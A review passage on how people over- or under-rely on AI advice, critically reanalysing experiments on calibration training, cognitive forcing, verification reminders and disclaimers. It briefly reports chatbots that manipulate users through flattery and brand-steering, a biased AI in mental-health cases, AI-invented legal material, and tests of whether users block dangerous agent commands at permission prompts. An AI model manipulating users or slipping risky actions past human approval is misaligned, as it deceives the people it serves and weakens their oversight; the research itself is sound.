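In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried to correct people's overall view of their ability, not their confidence in each answer. In their experiment, 249 people solved two sets of six logical reasoning problems. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of the six problems in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

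People who overestimated their score on the first set switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated their score correctly. He and colleagues concluded that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. But underreliance could also lead to overestimation. Because the AI was usually right, people who ignored it would score lower, and their estimates would be more likely to be too high.

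Between the two sets, about half of the participants received a tutorial in which they solved four problems and saw the right answers. If they chose wrongly, they also read why their answer was wrong and the other one was right. The AI was wrong on two of the four problems, so participants saw its mistakes too. The table compares people's results before and after the tutorial.

| | Overestimated their first score (50 people) | Underestimated their first score (37 people) |
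|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Correct after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
| Switched to the AI's answer in any disagreement | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |

People who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, but none of their gains met the strict threshold that He and colleagues had set for testing several hypotheses. People who had underestimated themselves did much worse afterwards, and most of their losses met that threshold. He and colleagues suggest that these people became overconfident after learning they were better than they had thought, or lost faith in the AI after seeing its mistakes. But these people switched to the AI's answer as often as before, which fits poorly with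 either explanation.

Regression to the mean may be a simpler explanation. The researchers sorted people by comparing their estimates with their scores on only six problems. Someone who made a few lucky guesses might expect three right answers and get five, which would put them in the underestimating group. They would probably be less lucky on the next six problems, and their score would fall with or without a tutorial. The underestimating group's accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, close to the average of 57% for all participants over both sets. The overestimating group's accuracy rose towards that average.

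The same problem affects the evidence that the tutorial improved self-assessment. Among these 87 people, the average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. But the analysis excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the remaining errors were likely to shrink even without the tutorial. He and colleagues also found that people whose self-assessment error (estimated score minus actual score) decreased tended to improve their accuracy, with a correlation as strong as −0.77 among those who had overestimated themselves. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because a higher actual score automatically lowers the error.

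The fairest test compares everyone randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone who was not. In that comparison, the tutorial had no reliable effect on accuracy or any measure of reliance on the second set of problems. He et al. think that gains for some people may have cancelled out losses for others. That is possible, but to show it they would need to sort the people who had no tutorial in the same way and check whether their scores changed less than the scores of people who had the tutorial.

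### Confidence when the adviser is a language model

Neither of these studies used a chatbot, and both gave people a small set of possible answers. Koch's review, which covers research up to March 2026, still cites them as its main evidence on how self-assessment affects reliance. Research with language models suggests that people's confidence may be harder to correct than it was in the older quizzes. The overestimation that Fernandes and colleagues found persisted even when people were promised extra pay.

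An AI can also change the self-confidence that training is meant to correct. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more sure of themselves after they stopped using it, and immediate feedback only partly reduced this effect. People who have learned to judge their own accuracy may therefore need to check their accuracy again after using a confident assistant.

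## Interfaces that make people think before accepting the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing changes when and how the AI's advice appears, so that people do some of their own thinking before accepting it. Unlike calibration training, it requires no practice beforehand. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

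Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice, and later studies of forcing still use their experiment as the reference point. They wanted to know why adding explanations to AI advice had done so little to reduce overreliance. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, better explanations would not help until something made people read them.

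### The meal experiment

The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten options, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time.

The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most, which was already low in carbohydrates. For example, given a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. A participant could catch such an error by looking at the photograph.

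Two ordinary designs showed the advice immediately, along with the ingredients the AI had recognized and the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of four replacements. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanations in a different way:

- **Asking for advice.** The advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
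- **Deciding first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Waiting.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

Participants in a sixth condition had no AI. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions. In the conditions with an AI, its answers were wrong on three of the 12 questions.

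| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the advice was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with ordinary explanations. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show whether it is better to make people wait for the AI's answer, decide before seeing it, or ask for it.

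Forcing barely changed the share of all questions people answered correctly, which suggests that they answered fewer correctly when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not publish accuracy for those questions alone, but arithmetic gives an estimate. With ordinary explanations, people were right on 56% of all questions and on 8% of the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. That means they were right on about (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75, or 72%, of the other questions. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%.

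In 100 questions, forcing would thus add about five right answers where the AI was wrong and remove about four where it was right. That is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. On this task, though, participants could have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given them the right ingredient 75% of the time.

### Better judgment or more rejection?

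With forcing, people became readier to reject the AI's advice, and they also seem to have become better at choosing which advice to reject. If choosing any other ingredient counts as rejecting the AI's suggestion, people with ordinary explanations rejected 36% of wrong suggestions and about 28% of right ones. With forcing, they rejected 52% of wrong suggestions and about 33% of right ones. Discrimination (d′) therefore rises from roughly 0.22 to 0.49, while the criterion (c) falls from about 0.47 to 0.20.

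A second calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose forcing had made people ignore the AI on a random selection of questions and answer those as well as the group without AI did. To improve their accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on an additional 39% or so of the questions. Their accuracy when the AI was right would then have fallen by about 23 points, far more than the estimated five. So they probably ignored it more selectively, unless those who ignored it were much better at the task than the average participant.

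The evidence that forcing improves discrimination is still weak, because the estimated loss when the AI was right is imprecise. The overall scores each have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true loss could be around 12 points. In that case, d′ with forcing would be only about 0.30, and nearly all of the change would be a shift in criterion. Even at the more favorable estimate of 0.49, people accept almost half of the wrong advice they receive.

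The type of error probably helped too, since people who looked at the photograph before the advice arrived had a good chance of noticing the rice. Waiting thirty seconds would help them much less if the AI had invented a court case or misquoted a drug dose, because the right answer would not be visible on the screen.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and split participants in half by score. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for ordinary explanations and the second is for forcing.

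| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% → 68% | 45% → 44% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (ingredient) | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
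| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

They concluded that forcing people to think first helped those with a high need for cognition more, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and people with a low need for cognition. The high group did improve more at giving the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But both groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

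Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group, but only the first drop was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two drops differed, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report testing the difference. The low group also followed less of the wrong advice to begin with, but not because its members were more alert. With ordinary explanations, they chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 16% in the high group.

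Some of the same researchers have nevertheless built on the idea that designs should suit the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users. The meal experiment gives little support for using cognitive forcing only with people who like to think, since the others caught wrong ingredients nearly as often.

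People who trusted the AI more, or were more willing to use the system often, did worse when its advice was wrong. This doesn't show that trust caused their mistakes, because participants gave these ratings after each set of questions, and anyone who had caught the AI's errors had good reason to trust it less. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, but the differences in trust and willingness to use them were small enough to be due to chance. Only the high group clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

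Participants in the meal experiment were paid to finish the task, so it could not measure how many users would leave a product that made them think first. A commentator in the *Communications of the ACM* article "Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think" expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles more readily than consumers, who usually abandon products that demand mental effort. A chatbot company would therefore have to consider how many users it might lose.

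### Deciding first and asking someone else

Berger and colleagues found in pooled data that people who decide before seeing the AI's answer tend to stick to their own. The researchers used the same data to test an alternative in which one person and the AI decide separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice themselves. But the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right, far less often than people who received the advice.

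These averages give a d′ of about 0.48 for the second person, compared with 0.43 for people reconsidering their own answer, so the second person was hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain seems to come from removing people's attachment to their first answer, and the gain depends on the AI being right more often than not.

Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining decisions that people had already made, so no pair of people worked this way. The second person would have to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital might pay for that, but someone asking a chatbot about a recipe has no second person.

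### Questions about an AI's plan

None of the designs in the meal experiment asked people about the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did test questions, using the work plans that many AI tools now produce before they write a document. A plan lists the AI's proposed steps, so a user can in principle spot a misunderstanding before reading a long draft.

In the experiment, 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a tidied set of council minutes and a news summary. GPT-4o had written all the plans and drafts in advance. Only the plans for the review analysis, the minutes and the news summary contained a deliberate flaw, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

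Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. They then answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers had promised a bonus for good feedback. There were four groups:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** Participants chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI might have assumed in writing it. They could pick from suggested answers or write their own.
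- **What if (50 people).** Participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** Participants answered the assumptions question and then the "what if" questions.
- **No questions (60 people).** Participants clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted flaw, or if it found no flaw in a plan that had none. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both prompts, the group with no questions and the "what if" group. Overreliance, which here meant accepting flawed work, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. On both measures, only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the assumptions group did not do reliably better than the group with no questions.

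Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions prompt the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their results support only the claim that it worked better than the "what if" prompt, which may have made people do slightly worse. A designer deciding whether to add a prompt needs to know how it compares with asking no questions.

### Real flaws or more objections?

People given the assumptions prompt caught more real flaws than the "what if" group, with no sign that they raised more false alarms. This suggests that they were better at telling flawed work from sound work, not just more inclined to complain. They wrongly objected to sound work least often of all the groups, although the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. A vague complaint about a flawed plan should not have counted as a success, because accurate feedback had to identify the planted flaw.

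But only two plans could reveal false alarms, and one of those was a warm-up plan for a 45-word library notice. The evidence that people did not become too critical therefore comes largely from the other plan, which was for a persuasive essay.

The groups may also have differed in who stayed to the end. The researchers assigned people in rotation, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with the assumptions prompt. If less patient people gave up on the assumptions prompt, those who remained might have written better feedback even if the prompt had no effect.

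More seriously, the paper's appendix contradicts its main results. Its statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, estimates accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no questions and 58% in the "what if" group. This is the reverse of the order in the main text. The appendix also reports that people did better on the flawed plans, while the main text reports that they did worse.

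Most likely, the model counted mistakes as successes. If so, the correct figures would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the group with no questions, a larger benefit than the main analysis could establish. If the appendix is right as printed, the prompt made people less accurate. The appendix also gives two very different p-values for this comparison, .002 and .33. Until the researchers resolve the conflict, we can't tell from this experiment whether the assumptions prompt is better than asking no questions.

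The results offer little support for tailoring prompts to people who enjoy thinking. This trait, called need for cognition, had no clear relationship with accuracy (p = .07). Letting the effects of the prompts vary with people's traits and experience of AI did not reliably improve the statistical model either (p = .27).

### How the questions felt to use

Overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups. People found the assumptions prompt the least mentally demanding of the three, and reliably less demanding than the two prompts combined. They rated the combination as the most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce overreliance. As in the meal experiment, people's opinions of a design were a poor indicator of how well it reduced overreliance.

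Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked through some of the tasks. Before answering any questions, five of them focused on the draft rather than the plan. Both prompts led people back to the plan, and often to the source document. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant returned to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

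Six of the 12 interviewees preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the "what if" prompt. One person found the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking. The interviewees repeated the same tasks under each condition, so they already knew the material by the second and third rounds.

The suggested answers may explain part of the difference between the prompts. GPT-4o wrote them for each step, so participants could read a possible assumption instead of thinking of one, whereas the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. The assumptions prompt thus gave people information about the plan as well as a reason to reflect, much like the targeted question that helped Cruz and Lombrozo's readers recognize circular explanations. Researchers could separate these two effects by comparing the assumptions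 prompt with a version that has no suggested answers.

### Tests of forcing in 2025 and 2026

Other recent results on forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that warns users about manipulative chatbot replies, such as those that flatter them or favor a brand. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices. People without the tool followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who saw a warning at the right moment followed 54%. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63%, which was not reliably different from the rate in either of the other groups.

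Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from writing. Its result still counts against the assumption that more effort means more protection. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may distract people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. They also measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so we don't know whether the successful warning would also have made people less likely to follow good advice.

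*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing increased uncritical acceptance of automated advice in some studies. But *First Impressions* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes by combining explanations with guided reflection. The meal experiment found no gain in accuracy, though none of these studies repeated its task.

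An interface can lead people to reject more wrong AI advice without making them better at telling wrong advice from right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), a preregistered experiment, compared interfaces that presented AI advice in more or less detail, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice. With another, they rejected 35% of wrong advice and 23% of right advice. The resulting d′, a measure of how well people distinguished wrong advice from right, is about 0.31 for the first and 0.38 for the second, so the first was no better at helping people find the errors. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of the advice that people rejected was right.

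## Reminders to verify and instructions to stay sceptical

Cognitive forcing makes people wait, choose or write. Most chatbots only show a one-line reminder that the AI can make mistakes, with a suggestion to check its answers. This costs the company almost nothing and barely slows users down, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a reminder of this kind with two more elaborate ways of presenting AI advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They analysed answers from 397 of the 400 online workers they recruited. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. For one reasoning question, participants had to pick the best explanation for why cyclists who always choose to wear a helmet have fewer collisions, even though compulsory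 helmets do not reduce collisions overall. The correct answer was that only very careful riders wear helmets voluntarily.

Participants first answered each question alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, answered again and gave a new rating. They could earn a small bonus for a correct answer at either stage. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice for every question and chose between them at random. The four groups saw it in different forms:

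- **Control (99 people).** The advice gave an answer and explained it.
- **Reminder (100 people).** The same advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting (98 people).** Red and pink shading marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer (100 people).** The advice argued for an answer without naming it, or set out the calculation for a jar without the last step.

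### Measuring reliance when people and the AI disagree

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who already agrees has no decision to make. They calculated two rates and combined them into an appropriate reliance ratio:

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) = helpful advice followed / all helpful advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = unhelpful advice rejected / all unhelpful advice

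Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. A higher ratio is supposed to mean more appropriate reliance. On the reasoning questions, right advice counted as helpful and wrong advice as unhelpful, even if the person's first answer had also been wrong.

Accuracy on those questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. Participants would have reached 62.1% by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it. (If half of the advice had been right, as the researchers intended, this maximum should have been about 68%. The published figures fit better with about 41% of the advice being right.) None of the three designs reliably changed accuracy compared with the control group.

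The table shows how people responded to advice on the reasoning questions. Bo and colleagues did not calculate discrimination (d′) or the criterion (c), so the last two rows were calculated from their published rates.

| | Control | Reminder | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
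| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly, and only on the reasoning questions (p = .04). This is weak evidence because the researchers made 12 comparisons with the control group's ratio, counting three ways of scoring the jar questions, and did not correct for the number of tests. The tests also appear to be one-sided, since the p-value is .5 in places where two groups had identical rates. A two-sided test would have given about .08 for the reminder.

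### A ratio that rewards suspicion

The appropriate reliance ratio can rise just because people become more suspicious. Without a prompt, the user in the 1,000-answer example accepted 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. Under Prompt A, the user accepted 79% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which raised the ratio to 1.58. That rise is nearly as large as the one the reminder produced, but d′ stayed near 0.8 and the user handled fewer answers correctly.

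Extreme suspicion raises the ratio even further. With the same d′, a user who accepted only 20% of right answers would accept about 5% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 4. This user would handle 350 of the 1,000 answers correctly, compared with 800 without a prompt. The ratio rises because, as people accept fewer answers overall, their acceptance rate for wrong answers falls by a larger proportion than their rate for right ones.

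The problem appears in real data on highlighting. Highlighting made people reject more of both kinds of advice, and d′ rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. The change in criterion alone would have raised the ratio from 1.17 to about 1.26, roughly half of the increase.

The reminder's result is more promising. People who saw it rejected more wrong advice and slightly less right advice, which greater suspicion cannot explain. Discrimination rose from 0.26 to 0.70, while the criterion hardly moved. But each group had only about 50 chances to switch to a right answer and 120 to resist a wrong one. With so few decisions, the gain of 0.44 has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so the reminder may not have improved discrimination. These decisions also all came from the same two questions.

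The reminder told participants to verify the advice, but Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult other sources, so they could only think about it again. The reminder might help more when people can look things up, provided they do.

### Counting beans

The jar questions did not confirm the benefit. The jars held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans, and the AI's advice ranged from far too low to far too high. Participants' estimates were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. If they had always submitted the closer estimate, their own or the AI's, the average error would have been 29.0%.

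An estimate can move part of the way towards the AI's, so the researchers measured the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Bo and colleagues counted a person as relying on the AI if the weight exceeded a threshold, and tried three values for it. Here, too, d′ comes from their published rates.

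| Weight of advice that counts as reliance | d′, control | d′, reminder | d′, highlighting | d′, implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Above 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The reminder group did better than the control group at the lowest and highest thresholds but not at the middle one, and none of the differences in the ratio was significant. At the middle threshold, people given the implicit answer followed 45% of the helpful advice and 45% of the unhelpful advice. Leaving out the last step of the calculation made them use the advice less, but no more selectively. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

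### Confidence after wrong decisions

Across all four groups, people's confidence on the reasoning questions rose more after a wrong decision (following unhelpful advice or rejecting helpful advice) than after a right one (p = .02). Within individual groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting (p = .03), which suggests that highlighting uncertain words did not make people appropriately uncertain.

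The reminder did somewhat better, because people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .04). No other group showed this pattern. On the jar questions, only the implicit-answer group gained more confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones, and that difference disappeared among people who had followed the advice.

These comparisons use changes in confidence, which can be misleading. Someone who starts with the right answer and a confidence of 4 out of 5 can gain only one point, while someone who starts at 2 can gain three. Confidence could therefore rise more after wrong decisions even if people ended up surer of their right ones. To measure metacognitive sensitivity, the researchers would have to compare the final ratings for right and wrong answers.

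### Telling people to be sceptical

A company could also give people one stronger warning before they start. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 131 people at Paderborn University in Germany. They ran each of two tasks once in a laboratory and once online. In one task, people sorted coloured shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

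Everyone first classified 216 images alone. One to ten days later, they classified the same images again with advice from a simulated AI. For the first 72 images, the advice had a 90% chance of being right. Over the next 72, that chance fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, before returning to 90% for the rest. The three best performers in the laboratory each won €40, and the best online participants also received a bonus.

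The researchers told both groups that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. They also told the sceptical group that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting the others. They told this group to stay cautious and decide for itself when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to which advice people rejected:

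| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Rejected right advice | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| d′ for telling wrong advice from right | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The last two rows again come from the published rates. Peters and Scharlau also report a d′, but theirs measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart. It rose from 0.95 when people worked alone to 1.83 with the AI. The gain was 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group, a difference that could be chance. But the sceptical group benefited slightly but reliably less from correct advice. It also suffered slightly less from wrong advice, though that difference could be chance too.

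The result was much the same for images where the AI contradicted a person's earlier answer. The sceptical group switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was wrong and 74% of the time when it was right, compared with about 35% and 74% for the neutral group. People in both groups could clearly tell better advice from worse, but the instruction to be sceptical did not improve this ability.

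Peters and Scharlau calculated that the acceptance rates were at least 12 times more likely if the instruction had no effect than if it had one. That overstates the certainty, because their analysis treated 28,296 decisions as independent although each person made 216 of them. A large benefit would probably still have shown up with this many decisions. Only the laboratory experiment with shapes hinted at a benefit, and the results of the online version of the same task went in the opposite direction.

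The comparison may underestimate the effect of a warning on people who have never heard that AI makes mistakes, because the neutral group was also told that it does. Participants also received the sceptical instruction only once, before a long series of images, and may have stopped thinking about it. It is unclear from the trust ratings whether people noticed the AI getting worse, because trust rose after the decline in quality according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its discussion.

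### Disclaimers for students, patients and older users

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a similar reminder before Bo, Wan and Anderson did. In spring 2024, the researchers gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university access to a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment on databases. For about half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a warning to double-check them. Students answered the first question on their own, then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

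The tutor was bad at this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it. Those who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14, a difference that was just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Meanwhile, students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Because the tutor's help was mostly harmful, students would have done better by ignoring all of it. The smaller loss among those who saw the disclaimers could therefore equally reflect more suspicion of the tutor in general or a better ability to tell its good help from its bad.

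A later trial tested the standard warning below ChatGPT's replies: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. The students then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

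So few students in either group followed the AI that the warning had little room to reduce reliance. The estimate is also imprecise, since the odds of changing a diagnosis with the warning could have been less than half or more than twice the odds without it. And the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the trial cannot show whether the warning would have helped students reject wrong diagnoses in particular.

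Reminders can change people's stated intentions more easily than their behaviour. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and sleep. Half saw versions with source labels and a note that advised checking the answer. This group was more inclined to verify the answer (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41) but about as willing to rely on it as the others. More of them opened a panel of source information (42% compared with 27%), but this difference was not quite significant (p = .07).

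Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in "trust calibration". Their index subtracts people's intention to verify from their intention to rely, after putting both on a common scale. But everyone read the same answers, and the researchers did not vary whether those answers were right. A person who had become suspicious of every answer would have scored better, so the index has the same weakness as the appropriate reliance ratio.

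*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had weaker and more mixed effects than other measures. It describes a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. More specific information seemed to work better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors on three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, such descriptions show people which answers to examine.

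### Why a fixed reminder may fade

None of these experiments tested whether a reminder still works after weeks of use. Participants in the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson saw their reminder only four times. The researchers expect its effect to weaken through alarm fatigue, a form of habituation in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded.

A chatbot's reminder to check its answers is an obvious candidate for habituation. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, a user who obeys the reminder every time must check all 1,000 to find the 200 wrong ones. Most checks will seem like wasted effort, and skipping them will usually do no visible harm. The reminder also looks the same below right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the user choose which ones to check. It can help people find errors only by making them look harder, and habituation would gradually weaken that effect.

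Designers of computer security warnings have faced this problem for years. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulation by chatbots, cites "From Warning to Wallpaper", a 2016 article by Anderson and colleagues on why the brain habituates to such warnings.

The most relevant recent figures come from Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that asks users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of these permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. The company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

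Habituation could explain this, but so could tiredness. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, unless Anthropic randomised when the dangerous command appeared. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Finally, permission prompts differ from advice below an answer, which people can ignore without clicking anything.

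Anthropic's data from real users show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently still exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge. The comparison does not show how good that judgment is, because a user may reject a sound plan out of preference, and most of the commands users approve are probably safe.

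There is much less field evidence on disclaimers for AI answers, and Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of any kind. They point instead to a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI-invented material by May 2026, long after chatbots began to carry warnings. Warnings therefore do not stop every such error, but we cannot tell from the database how many they prevent.

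Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest avoiding habituation by varying the reminder within the conversation or showing it only when errors are especially likely. They also expect fixed reminders to work best for new or occasional users, who are therefore the most likely to be worse off when companies remove the warnings. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies have done this for medical questions. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that dropping the disclaimers would make people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more.

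## Assistants that ask questions and guide reflection

Unlike a fixed reminder, which is the same below every answer, a language model can ask questions that fit the user's problem, such as what they are taking for granted or what they want to achieve. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested assistants that question, guide or challenge their users, but only one measured whether the resulting work was factually accurate.

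### Questions instead of answers

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, is a British company that applies behavioural science to public policy. In August 2025 it randomly assigned people to four groups:

- **No AI (1,163 people).** Participants answered every question alone.
- **Optional AI (1,018 people).** Participants could click to chat with Pip, an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
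- **Answering AI (862 people).** Pip gave advice freely. BIT's summary describes this advice as shown by default, but participants had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer.
- **Reflective AI (750 people).** Participants also had to message Pip, but BIT had instructed it to ask open questions instead of giving solutions. One suggested question was "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

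Each of the first four tasks targeted a well-known bias. Half of the participants saw one version of each task and half saw another, and the difference between the two groups' answers measured the bias.

- **Decoy effect.** Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price.
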